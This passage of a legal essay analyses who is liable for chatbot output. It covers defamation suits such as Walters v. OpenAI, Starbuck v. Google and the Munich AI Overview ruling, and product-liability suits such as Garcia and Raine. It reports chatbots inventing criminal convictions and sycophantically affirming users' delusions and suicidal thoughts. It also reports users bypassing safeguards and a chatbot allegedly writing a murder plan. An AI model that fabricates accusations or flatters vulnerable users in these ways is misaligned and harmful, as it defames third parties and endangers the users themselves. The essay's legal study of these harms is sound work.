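| Generated answer with memory | "You were right about Doe. He was convicted of fraud after cheating homeowners like you." | The service, unless Dana had supplied the conviction | Speaker |

The first two are easy, and Schnapper conceded both in *Gonzalez*. In an almost identical example, he said a search engine isn't liable for linking to a defamatory story about John Doe, or for showing a snippet from it that calls him a shoplifter. But he argued that YouTube's thumbnails, the small preview pictures for videos, were partly the company's own content because the company supplied the web address embedded in them. Under the material contribution test, adding a web address shouldn't matter, since it doesn't make a statement about Doe false.

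A snippet can still change the meaning of its source. If the customer had written "I thought Doe took my deposit and ran, but he came back and finished", software that displayed only "Doe took my deposit and ran" would have created the accusation by cutting the sentence short. Kozinski's editor likewise becomes responsible for the libel by deleting the word "not".

The summary is the hardest of the five. The service wrote every word, and a court that takes "creation" literally might treat the summary as the service's own content for that reason alone. But if the summary had read "One customer says Doe kept a deposit and didn't finish the job", the service would have added nothing to what made the original post unlawful, and "digest" would describe its work well. The summary in the table is different because it turns one complaint into several and one job into a habit. Techdirt's *liability*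 reported that a Munich court classified Google's AI Overview as Google's own content in a case where the overview drew connections that none of the linked sources contained.

With the fourth service, there is no earlier statement for the company to host. Dana's question was neutral, and the training data contained no conviction for the builder. The company might look for a different John Doe with a criminal record and argue that it passed on accurate information about him. But the false part would be the link between that record and the builder, which the model produced.

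Dana's fifth service keeps notes from earlier conversations, in which she complained that Doe had ruined her kitchen, that builders always cheat her and that nobody takes her side. The notes make its answer warmer and more persuasive than the fourth service's, but the answer contains the same false conviction, and Dana never mentioned one. The provider was already the likely speaker in the fourth case, when it knew nothing about her, so personalization didn't make it the speaker.

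### What the user dictates and what the provider infers

Memory can even help a provider argue that an answer is not its own content. Suppose Dana misheard a neighbor and told the chatbot in March, "Doe was convicted of fraud in 2018." In June she asks what it knows about him, and it replies, "You told me that he was convicted of fraud in 2018." The answer depends completely on her history, but Dana supplied the false information, and the service only stored it and gave it back to her. The same is true if she asks for a review that accuses Doe of stealing her deposit and the model types it out. In both cases, she resembles a Roommate subscriber writing in the blank comments box.

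Lisa Blatt, Google's lawyer in *Gonzalez*, also argued that nothing in the statute or in defamation law depends on "the degree of tailoring", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Someone who tells a libel to a particular listener because that listener will enjoy it is still publishing it. For chatbots, this argument helps providers only when the information came from someone else. If it originated with the model, the provider is no safer giving a generic answer than a tailored one.

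Blatt also conceded that a website speaks for itself when it endorses content so strongly that it adopts the content as its own. Chatbots can easily do this. If Dana says that Doe stole her deposit and the chatbot replies, "Yes, he is a thief, and people should know", the accusation began with her, but the provider's system has endorsed it. A highly sycophantic model, meaning one that tends to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, will produce more answers like this, and its provider would have trouble claiming that it merely stores what users say.

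The harder cases involve inference. Suppose that, without any memory, a model completing the sentence "Doe is probably..." assigns a probability of 60 percent to "honest" and 10 percent to "dishonest." With Dana's complaints in memory, "honest" falls to 25 percent and "dishonest" rises to 50. The provider can argue that Dana's words caused the change, and that is true. But Doe can also correctly respond that the provider's training determined how strongly a customer's anger affects the model's output, and that Dana described a bad kitchen, while the judgment about his honesty came from the model.

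Doe has the stronger argument if the answer states a false fact, because a grievance isn't a false report of a conviction. A provider that uses the grievance to infer which accusation Dana will find convincing acts more like an author than one that gives everyone the same answer. The inference is evidence that the company's system selected the substance of the answer as well as its tone.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck* similarly alleged that Meta's tools had shown them celebrities and investors of their own race or national origin because that would make the plaintiffs more likely to respond. Seeborg rejected their discrimination claim because California's civil rights law forbids excluding customers, and these plaintiffs had been included. He did not decide whether such targeting made Meta an author. In *Suddeth*, he treated inferences about who should see a finished ad as part of hosting. Together,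 the two rulings suggest that an inference about a user counts toward authorship when it changes what the message says, not just who receives it.

To apply that distinction to a chatbot, a court would need the whole conversation, the notes stored in memory and the developer's standing instructions. Dana could save her side of the conversation and the provider controls the rest, but Doe has access to none of it when he files his complaint. A judge who dismissed his suit at the outset would do so without knowing who first mentioned a conviction.

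## False statements by chatbots in American and European courts

Losing Section 230 protection doesn't make a company liable for what its chatbot writes. If Doe, the builder in the earlier example, sues over the invented fraud conviction, he still has to prove defamation, which may be harder than showing the provider was the speaker. European courts often start from a different point, because EU law exempts a host from liability only while it stays neutral. German judges have ordered two AI companies to stop spreading false statements.

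### What a defamed person has to prove

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) listed the elements of defamation in Delaware, which are typical of American law:

1. the statement is defamatory;
2. the defendant published it to a third party;
3. it refers to the plaintiff;
4. the third party would understand it as defamatory;
5. it caused injury.

The First Amendment also requires proof of fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person such as Doe usually has to prove only negligence.

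In defamation law, one reader other than Doe is enough for publication, and Dana read the answer. Doe will have more trouble finding out what it said than if a newspaper had printed it, because he can't see Dana's screen. If he types in her question himself, he may get a different answer, because the model writes each reply afresh and his account doesn't contain her notes. An answer that only Doe has read also hasn't reached a third party. Personalization therefore tends to reduce the number of readers and make evidence harder to get, though Doe may still lose Dana as a customer.

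A false statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. Judges read the words in context, which for a tailored answer includes the rest of the conversation. A warning under the chat box helps the provider. The plaintiff's case is stronger if the chatbot told Dana "You were right about Doe," because those words present the conviction as confirmation of something Dana saw for herself. A judge could also reason, however, that sensible people discount what a chatbot says when it always agrees with them.

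Fault is the hardest element to apply, because nobody at the company chose the words or read them before Dana did. A court can instead look for carelessness in how the company built and tested the model, or in how it responded to complaints. But a complaint usually concerns particular wording, and the model may word the claim differently for the next user. A filter that blocks "Doe was convicted of fraud in 2018" won't necessarily catch "Doe has a record of cheating clients".

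### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, sued OpenAI in what the company's law firm, Gibson Dunn (2025), called the first case of its kind. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open the link. After more questions, it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of fraud and embezzlement. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that this was untrue and never published it.

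OpenAI asked the Georgia court to dismiss the suit, arguing among other things that a chatbot's output is not publication. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that the court refused without explanation, and the parties then gathered evidence. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three independent reasons.

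Cason first held that a reasonable person in Riehl's position could not have concluded that the output stated "actual facts", according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and he had just received a reply saying it could not read the document. He also admitted that he had not believed the summary, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

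Cason also found that OpenAI was not at fault. OpenAI's expert described the company's efforts to reduce errors and warn users, and Walters offered no evidence to rebut him. His lawyer argued instead that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason rejected the idea that a developer is liable for every false statement its model makes up because it knows the model sometimes does this, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog. Walters also failed to show actual malice, because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Finally, he had no recoverable damages.

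Walters had compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who admits that a rumor may be false but passes it on anyway, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The argument is a good one, because a gossip who adds such a warning can still be liable, and OpenAI's terms of service give much the same warning when they tell users not to treat output as "a sole source of truth". The AEI, a think tank, saw the ruling as an incentive for companies to disclose their products' flaws, though adding a disclaimer also costs far less than building a more accurate model.

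But Cason relied on more than the disclaimers. Riehl was a journalist who had seen a link fail and had the means to check the answer. Dana asked a simple question and got a confidently worded answer that matched her suspicions. A provider could cite *Walters* against Doe on negligence if it had made similar efforts to prevent errors, but the case helps it much less on how a reasonable reader would understand the answer.

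### Starbuck v. Google

Before suing Google, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over a chatbot's false claim that he took part in the January 6 attack on the Capitol. He later dropped that case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). His suit against Google lists 22 outputs from its AI tools between August and October 2025. Some included claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, and another included the claim that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google did not argue that any of these claims were true.

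On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the defamation case against Google. Google's motion challenged publication, actual malice and damages. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not need to decide either point. The scholars Eugene Volokh and Bambauer discussed why Section 230 offers no protection here in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). *Can AI Libel You?* also calls Delaware's pleading rules unusually permissive.

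Those rules explain much of the result, because a Delaware plaintiff has to show at this stage only that success is possible, not probable. To show publication, Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about things Google's AI had told them, and that the AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system he called a habitual liar. Adams replied that she could not assume, in Google's favor, that the system never told the truth.

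Adams treated actual malice similarly. Starbuck had complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee who had tried to help wrote to him that she had failed and resigned. Google's legal department then received two written notices from him, on or after July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. He also alleged that the AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with, and that it had fabricated sources. Adams thought all of this together justified letting him look for evidence.

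The AI's supposed admissions are very weak evidence. A language model produces likely text, so it can produce a false confession about its designers' motives just as it produced the false claim about a shooting. It also had no access to a count of other people's conversations unless Google had connected it to such records. The notices are the serious part of the case, but Starbuck will still have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or acted recklessly. Adams had not seen the notices and was willing to assume that they identified the same 22 claims. If they complained only about an invented assault, they might not have told anyone at Google that the model would later invent a shooting.

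Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams answered that Cason had ruled after the parties had gathered evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, while she had no evidence of which disclaimers Google had shown to which users. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement. The two rulings conflict less on disclaimers than their outcomes suggest, because Walters also got past a motion to dismiss before losing on the evidence, and Google can raise its warnings again. The clearest factual difference is that Starbuck says he warned the company first.

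### The European test for hosts

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 exempts a host from liability for illegal material its users store if the host doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly once it does. The rule comes from a directive of 2000, and the EU's Court of Justice has added the condition that the host must be neutral. A company loses the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the material or control over it.

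The court set out that test in *Google France* (2010). Advertisers had bought trademarks such as Louis Vuitton's as search keywords, and some of them sold imitations. The court held that Google could be a host for the ads if its role was merely technical, automatic and passive. Taking payment and matching keywords to searches did not make Google's role active, but helping to write the ad's text could count against it. Meta would have trouble qualifying as a host under this test in *Bouck*, because its generative tool could be seen as helping to write the ads.

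In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the court said that a marketplace plays an active role when it helps sellers by, for example, optimizing the presentation of their offers or promoting them. Read literally, this could cover every recommender system, since ranking is a form of promotion.

In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a case about copyright infringement by users of a video site and a file-hosting service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a platform doesn't acquire specific knowledge of illegal uploads just because it indexes videos automatically, offers a search function and recommends videos based on users' profiles or preferences. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Digital Services Act repeats this almost word for word. European law therefore comes close to establishing that a feed doesn't lose its exemption from liability through automated tailoring alone, a question that divides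 American judges. But the court was discussing what YouTube knew, so a plaintiff could still argue that a company controls what it ranks.

The act also lets a host keep its exemption when it voluntarily searches for illegal content in good faith, so companies aren't penalized for being careful. But according to another recital, the exemption doesn't cover information the provider supplies itself. If a chatbot's answer is the provider's own, it falls outside the exemption whether or not it is tailored to the user.

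In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice also limited the hosting exemption. An unknown person had posted an ad on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator was jointly responsible under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), had to identify ads containing sensitive data before publishing them, and could not use the exemption to avoid those duties.

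*Russmedia* concerned marketplace ads, so it does not settle whether a chatbot's answer is the AI company's own statement. It matters because an individual may have a data protection claim that the hosting exemption cannot block, even if a court treats the AI company as a host. Companies do not have that option. LG München I (2026), a regional court, held that the GDPR did not apply in the case of two Munich publishers because the regulation protects only natural persons.

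### Hamburg, Munich and Berlin

Under German law, the victim of a false statement can demand that whoever caused it stop, and doesn't have to prove fault. A company is directly responsible for statements it makes itself or adopts as its own. A company that merely helps people find statements made by others generally doesn't have to act until someone complains.

In August 2025, the Grok account on X replied to a user with a list of German organizations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any public money. The Hamburg regional court ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). The judges held that xAI had at least adopted the statement by presenting it on its own account. They gave no weight to the fact that an AI had written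 it. They reasoned that users would be particularly inclined to believe Grok's statements because it described them as fact-based. This is nearly the opposite of the reasoning about warnings in *Walters*.

The order is good evidence of how a German court reacts to an AI's statement, but it is weak authority because the court's reasoning is only a few paragraphs long, xAI had offered nothing to support the claim, and the reply was a public post rather than a private chat.

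The Munich judgment of May 28, 2026 (case 26 O 869/26) contains much more detailed reasoning. When someone typed one publisher's name into Google, the autocomplete function suggested adding the German word for "scam". Anyone who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, that began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices and subscription traps. The software had confused the publishers with unrelated companies. The summary's leading source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

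LG München I held that the overviews were Google's own statements. It reasoned that Google's AI had summarized the search results in its own words and order, added advice on what to do and, "above all", made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court found Google responsible for the AI's output because Google had introduced the AI and was the only party able to influence its algorithms. It therefore refused Google the exemption in Article 6.

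Google relied on two decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2018, that court had held that a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without search and no operator can check every page. The Munich judges answered that people can manage without AI Overviews, and that Google can at least compare an overview with the pages it draws on. In the other decision, from 2013, the federal court had treated autocomplete suggestions as the operator's own content, since its program built them from users' queries, but had still required action only after notice. The Munich judges thought an overview went well beyond autocomplete, because it gives an answer rather than suggesting a question.

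Google also argued that users know they should check the links. The court accepted that users can check them, but held that this doesn't excuse the original statement, just as a newspaper is responsible for a false front page even if the article inside corrects it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every source themselves.

The court's most persuasive argument is that if Google were not responsible for a claim its system invented, the victim could sue neither Google nor the linked websites, which never made the claim. The court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because the opinions came from an algorithm rather than anyone's convictions. In California, Davila used a similar idea to deny that personalized feeds were speech.

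Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, called the falsehood "ordinary enough" but the theory of liability far from ordinary. Because the publishers had complained twice, the judges did not decide whether Google's duty to check an overview begins only after a complaint. They also rejected part of the claim, including an objection to a sentence about working with a debt collector. The decision is a preliminary injunction, which Google has said it will appeal. In June, Google told the press that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*.

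Google is likely to cite a Berlin judgment issued four days after the Munich one. A perfume distributor sued because Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode named cheaper imitations of its brands. LG Berlin II (2026) held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own commercial communication. Following *Google France*, the court treated Google as supplying only the technical conditions for others to use the marks. It described the AI texts as a new format for search results and thought ordinary users would see them that way.

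The Berlin court did not decide whether Google was liable as an indirect contributor, because the distributor had told the judges that its claim did not concern a failure to act after notice. The Decoder nonetheless presented the ruling as the opposite of the Munich one, with Google liable only as an indirect contributor. The law firm SKW Schwarz argues in *KI Flash* (2026) that the rulings need not conflict, because the Berlin texts stayed close to their sources while the Munich ones added claims and advice. This distinction, which resembles the American material contribution test, reconciles the results but not the reasoning about control. The Munich court thought only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court thought Google had no decisive influence on what they produced.

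The Berlin judgment also bears indirectly on personalization. The judges distinguished their case from a 2018 trademark case in which a shopping site had chosen its search results by automatically analyzing customers' behavior. The Federal Court of Justice had treated that selection as the operator's own act. By that reasoning, a provider that uses behavioral data to choose which products to mention may find it harder to present itself as a neutral search engine.

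### One false answer to one user

Suppose Dana shows Doe her screen, and he sues over the sentence "He was convicted of fraud after cheating homeowners like you." The table shows the probable outcome of his claim under each line of reasoning.

| | *Walters* (Georgia) | *Starbuck* (Delaware) | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose statement is it? | Not decided | Not decided | The provider's |
| Do general warnings help the provider? | Yes | Perhaps, once there is evidence of what Dana saw | Probably not |
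| Must Doe prove fault? | Yes, at least negligence | Yes, at least negligence | Not for an order to stop |
| Likely result | The provider wins if it took reasonable care | The case continues to evidence-gathering | An order to stop, backed by fines |

Doe's position is strongest in Munich, but there he would win an injunction, which would stop the statement without compensating him for lost kitchen jobs. An American jury could award damages if Doe could show that someone at the company was careless and that Dana or her friends hired another builder because of the answer.

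None of these courts had to consider a chatbot that remembers its user. In Germany, the provider might argue that Dana's complaints steered the model. Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, summarizes a copyright case in which a court held that the operator of a language model controls its outputs and is liable for them. Control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but simple prompts are not enough. Dana complained about her kitchen in March and asked an ordinary question in June, which hardly amounts to provocation. The provider would have a better case if she had pushed the model for an hour to accuse Doe of something.

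A chatbot's memory of its users would make a German court order harder to obey. Google told the Munich court that its overviews had changed and no longer contained the offending text, but the judges found that the text could reappear. Those overviews responded to a known search, whereas a chatbot with memory could repeat the claim about Doe to any customer who has complained about a builder, in words chosen to suit that customer.

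## Harm from tailored conversation in lawsuits and experiments

Unlike Doe, who never took part in the chat that defamed him, the injured person in another group of lawsuits is usually the user. The plaintiffs object less to any single sentence than to months of conversation that adapted to one person. They allege that a chatbot agreed with the user, echoed his moods, drew on what he had confided and left him in danger. Like the parents in *Lemmon*, they treat the service as a badly designed product. But a chatbot works by producing sentences, so its design is harder to separate from its words than the design of Snapchat's filter, which displayed a speed.

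### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app on which people chat with artificial "Characters". Users can create their own Characters and adopt a "persona", which influences how Characters reply. Sewell Setzer III downloaded the app in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to Characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them, Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the conversations were sexual. He grew withdrawn and quit his school basketball team, and a therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 he exchanged a few messages with the Daenerys Character about coming home to her, and died by suicide moments later.

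His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on an earlier language model. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she let nearly all of the claims continue.

| Claim | Conway's ruling |
|---|---|
| Product liability for defective design | Continues for defects in the app, but not for ideas or expressions within it |
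| Failure to warn | Continues, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
| Negligence | Continues, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control |
| Negligence through breach of a Florida law on simulated sex online with under-16s | Continues, because neither side had argued the point in detail |
| Deceptive trade practices | Continues, because many Characters insisted that they were real people |
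| Unjust enrichment | Continues, because the company received Sewell's fees and personal data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, because there was no physical contact and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia |

On product liability, Conway noted that courts don't generally treat words or ideas as products. But a Florida trial judge had treated Lyft's app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver sued, because the man blamed the app for distracting the driver, not for anything expressed in it. Conway divided Garcia's complaint the same way. She classed the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems, the Characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to filter out indecent content as alleged design defects. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of" these alleged defects.

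That is plausible for the age check, which might have kept a 14-year-old out. It is less obvious for mannerisms such as typing "Uhm" or showing an ellipsis before a reply, since Sewell could have had much the same conversations without them.

Under Florida negligence law, a defendant usually has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had custody of Sewell. Conway relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions against it.

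Personalization played only a small part in the ruling. It came up most directly under unjust enrichment, where Garcia alleged that the company used Sewell's data to hold his attention and collect more data. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objected that nearly every business keeps customer data to encourage repeat visits, and that privacy law could hardly survive if this were unjust. Conway did not include memory among her examples of design choices. Garcia (2025) has since given it more weight, complaining in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee of chatbot memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

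Conway also kept Google in the case, partly because of a different kind of tailoring. Conway wrote that Google had fitted its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs and that these services were available only to sophisticated customers. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, the Supreme Court had refused to hold Twitter responsible for services it offered to everyone on the same terms.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her order is a trial judge's opinion on untested allegations, and other judges can disagree with it.

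### Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment. According to Courthouse News, its lawyers cited failed suits that blamed suicides on the Ozzy Osbourne song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference". AEI pointed out that many precedents supported the company's general point that courts dismiss negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful speech.

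The company based its argument on its users' right to receive speech, not on its own right to speak. Conway agreed that it could raise its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law that kept young men from buying beer. But she thought the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". To rely on a chatbot's resemblance to video games, they had to show that it also communicates ideas, which is why games are protected. Conway then turned to Justice Barrett's question in *Moody* about whether a person has made any expressive choice when a language model decides which posts are hateful. She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

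Goldman called this "clearly, categorically, unambiguously wrong", because speech is stringing words together, and thought the real uncertainty was over who the speaker was. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. They have the stronger argument on this narrow point. Barrett was discussing the removal of other people's posts, where any expression lies in the choice to remove them. A chatbot's sentence means something to its reader whether or not a person chose it, and Conway had just allowed the company to assert its readers' rights.

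The company could still lose even if the output is speech. Osbourne recorded one song for everybody and could not know who was listening or in what state of mind, whereas a chatbot replies to one person who may have just described how he feels. Tailoring therefore weakens the analogy with songs and games. The case of Michelle Carter is a closer comparison. She pressed her boyfriend by phone and text message to go through with his suicide, and in 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter and rejected her free-speech defense. A chatbot company is still not equivalent to Carter, because she knew exactly what she was encouraging and probably nobody at the company had read Sewell's messages.

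Goldman also rejected Conway's division between the app and the expression within it, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He cited an Illinois ruling, *Angelilli v. Activision*, which rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. He further argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check, since the Constitution forbids the government to require one. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month after Conway's order, when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

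His broader criticism matters more for sycophancy. A chatbot's tendency to agree with users comes from training, so it is a feature of the design, but it shows up only in what the chatbot writes. Conway addressed a similar overlap when she considered human mannerisms, and she counted the habit of writing "uhm" as design even though "uhm" is a word. Her reasoning suggests that a plaintiff could challenge a general tendency to agree, which a company can measure and change across millions of conversations, but not one opinion in one reply. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that claims about generative AI are more likely to survive a motion to dismiss the closer they come to challenging a system's design. Plaintiffs therefore have a reason to attribute bad answers to bad design.

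### Raine and the misuse defense

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine made this kind of argument in August 2025 when they sued OpenAI, which pleaded Section 230 in the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they alleged that ChatGPT had gradually become his "confidant and therapist". They also alleged that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, as it did when users asked for copyrighted material, but chose not to for self-harm. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, their claims include strict liability and negligence, for both defective design and failure to warn.

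Tailoring is central to the defect the Raines allege. Their complaint describes GPT-4o, the model Adam used, as having a persistent memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", mannerisms that imitated human empathy, and heightened sycophancy that mirrored and affirmed users' emotions. They allege that these features were designed to foster dependence and that they took the place of people who might have helped Adam.

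OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. On causation, OpenAI pointed to risk factors that predated his use of ChatGPT and to the more than 100 times ChatGPT had directed him to help.

In product liability law, misuse usually defeats a claim only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers lie about their age and ignore terms of service, so the defense looks weak on those points. OpenAI has a better argument that the safeguards were bypassed, though its strength depends on how much effort the bypass took. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that it took some care, but they also suggest that its software detected danger 100 times and the conversation continued. No court appears to have ruled on these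 arguments in the Raines' case.

### The Soelberg and Adams suits

Seven more suits followed in California state courts in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs alleged OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative".

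The next month, two estates sued over a killing and suicide in Connecticut. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, had killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court.

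Both estates argue that ChatGPT was defective mainly because it mirrored Soelberg's delusions. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that Adams's executor alleged ChatGPT had "eagerly accepted every seed" of those delusions and built them into a world with Soelberg at its center. Soelberg's estate alleged that, over hundreds of hours, ChatGPT affirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and told him he was not crazy.

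Judge Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit in April 2026, and his reasons bear on how courts may divide questions of causation. He wrote that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. OpenAI might also have known about one risk and not the other. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or caused either death. The state suit later joined other cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

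A third person's crime stands between the product and Adams's death, the same problem that defeated the Buffalo plaintiffs' claims against the main platforms. Her estate has a stronger answer, because ChatGPT allegedly confirmed to Soelberg that his own mother was a threat, whereas the feed that sent the Buffalo gunman racist videos did not pick out his victims. If the estate can prove that allegation, her death was a much more foreseeable result. But its best evidence on causation consists of particular statements, which look more like expression than design under Conway's division.

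The case brought by Soelberg's estate has a different weakness. The complaint describes a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe", so OpenAI can argue that his illness would have led him to those delusions anyway. Under California law, a product has to be a substantial factor in an injury, but not the only cause or even the main one. A prior illness therefore makes the case harder to prove but doesn't rule it out.

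### Whether OpenAI had a duty to outsiders

Victims of violence have also sued OpenAI over what it allegedly failed to report. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty people who were present at a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 2. Families of seven other victims had sued in April because OpenAI had not notified the police about the alleged shooter. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

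American law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from a third person. In the best-known exception, the California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient seriously threatens. A plaintiff could argue that the same duty should apply to a chatbot acting as "confidant and therapist". The comparison is imperfect because a therapist is a trained person who listens to every word and can judge whether a threat is serious.

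Memory narrows that gap a little, because a company whose chatbot remembers a user will find it harder to argue that it had no information about him. But information on a server is not the same as an employee's knowledge, an objection Goldman also raised to Seeborg's reasoning in *Bouck*. The claim is strongest if OpenAI's staff had reviewed an account before the violence.

### Proceeding No. 5431 and the state suits

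On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate 12 of the state-court cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, includes cases over deaths and cases over psychological injury. The cases share allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

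The local outlet Focal News reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the group had grown to 33 suits by December 1. Murphy's order decided only where the original cases would proceed. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

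One of the newer suits shows how hard mirroring can be to prove. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, and that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The count shows that the theme persisted, but only the full logs can show whether Mathias or the model introduced it, and whether the model went beyond what he had already written. The same applies to the invented conviction in Doe's case.

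Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependence. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of these suits yet.

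The states' claims are easier to pursue than the families'. The states allege that companies misled the public, as in Massachusetts's case against Meta. These claims concern a company's own statements, so the states can largely avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. The states also do not have to prove that a particular conversation caused a particular death.

Some complaints about tailoring involve more than sycophancy. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit, filed by November 2026, in which the plaintiff alleged that ChatGPT had fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then written a "personalized plan" for killing him. If the allegation is accurate, personalization may have made the plan more useful, but most people would call it dangerous no matter who had asked for it, and a generic plan for murder would also be a failure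 of the product.

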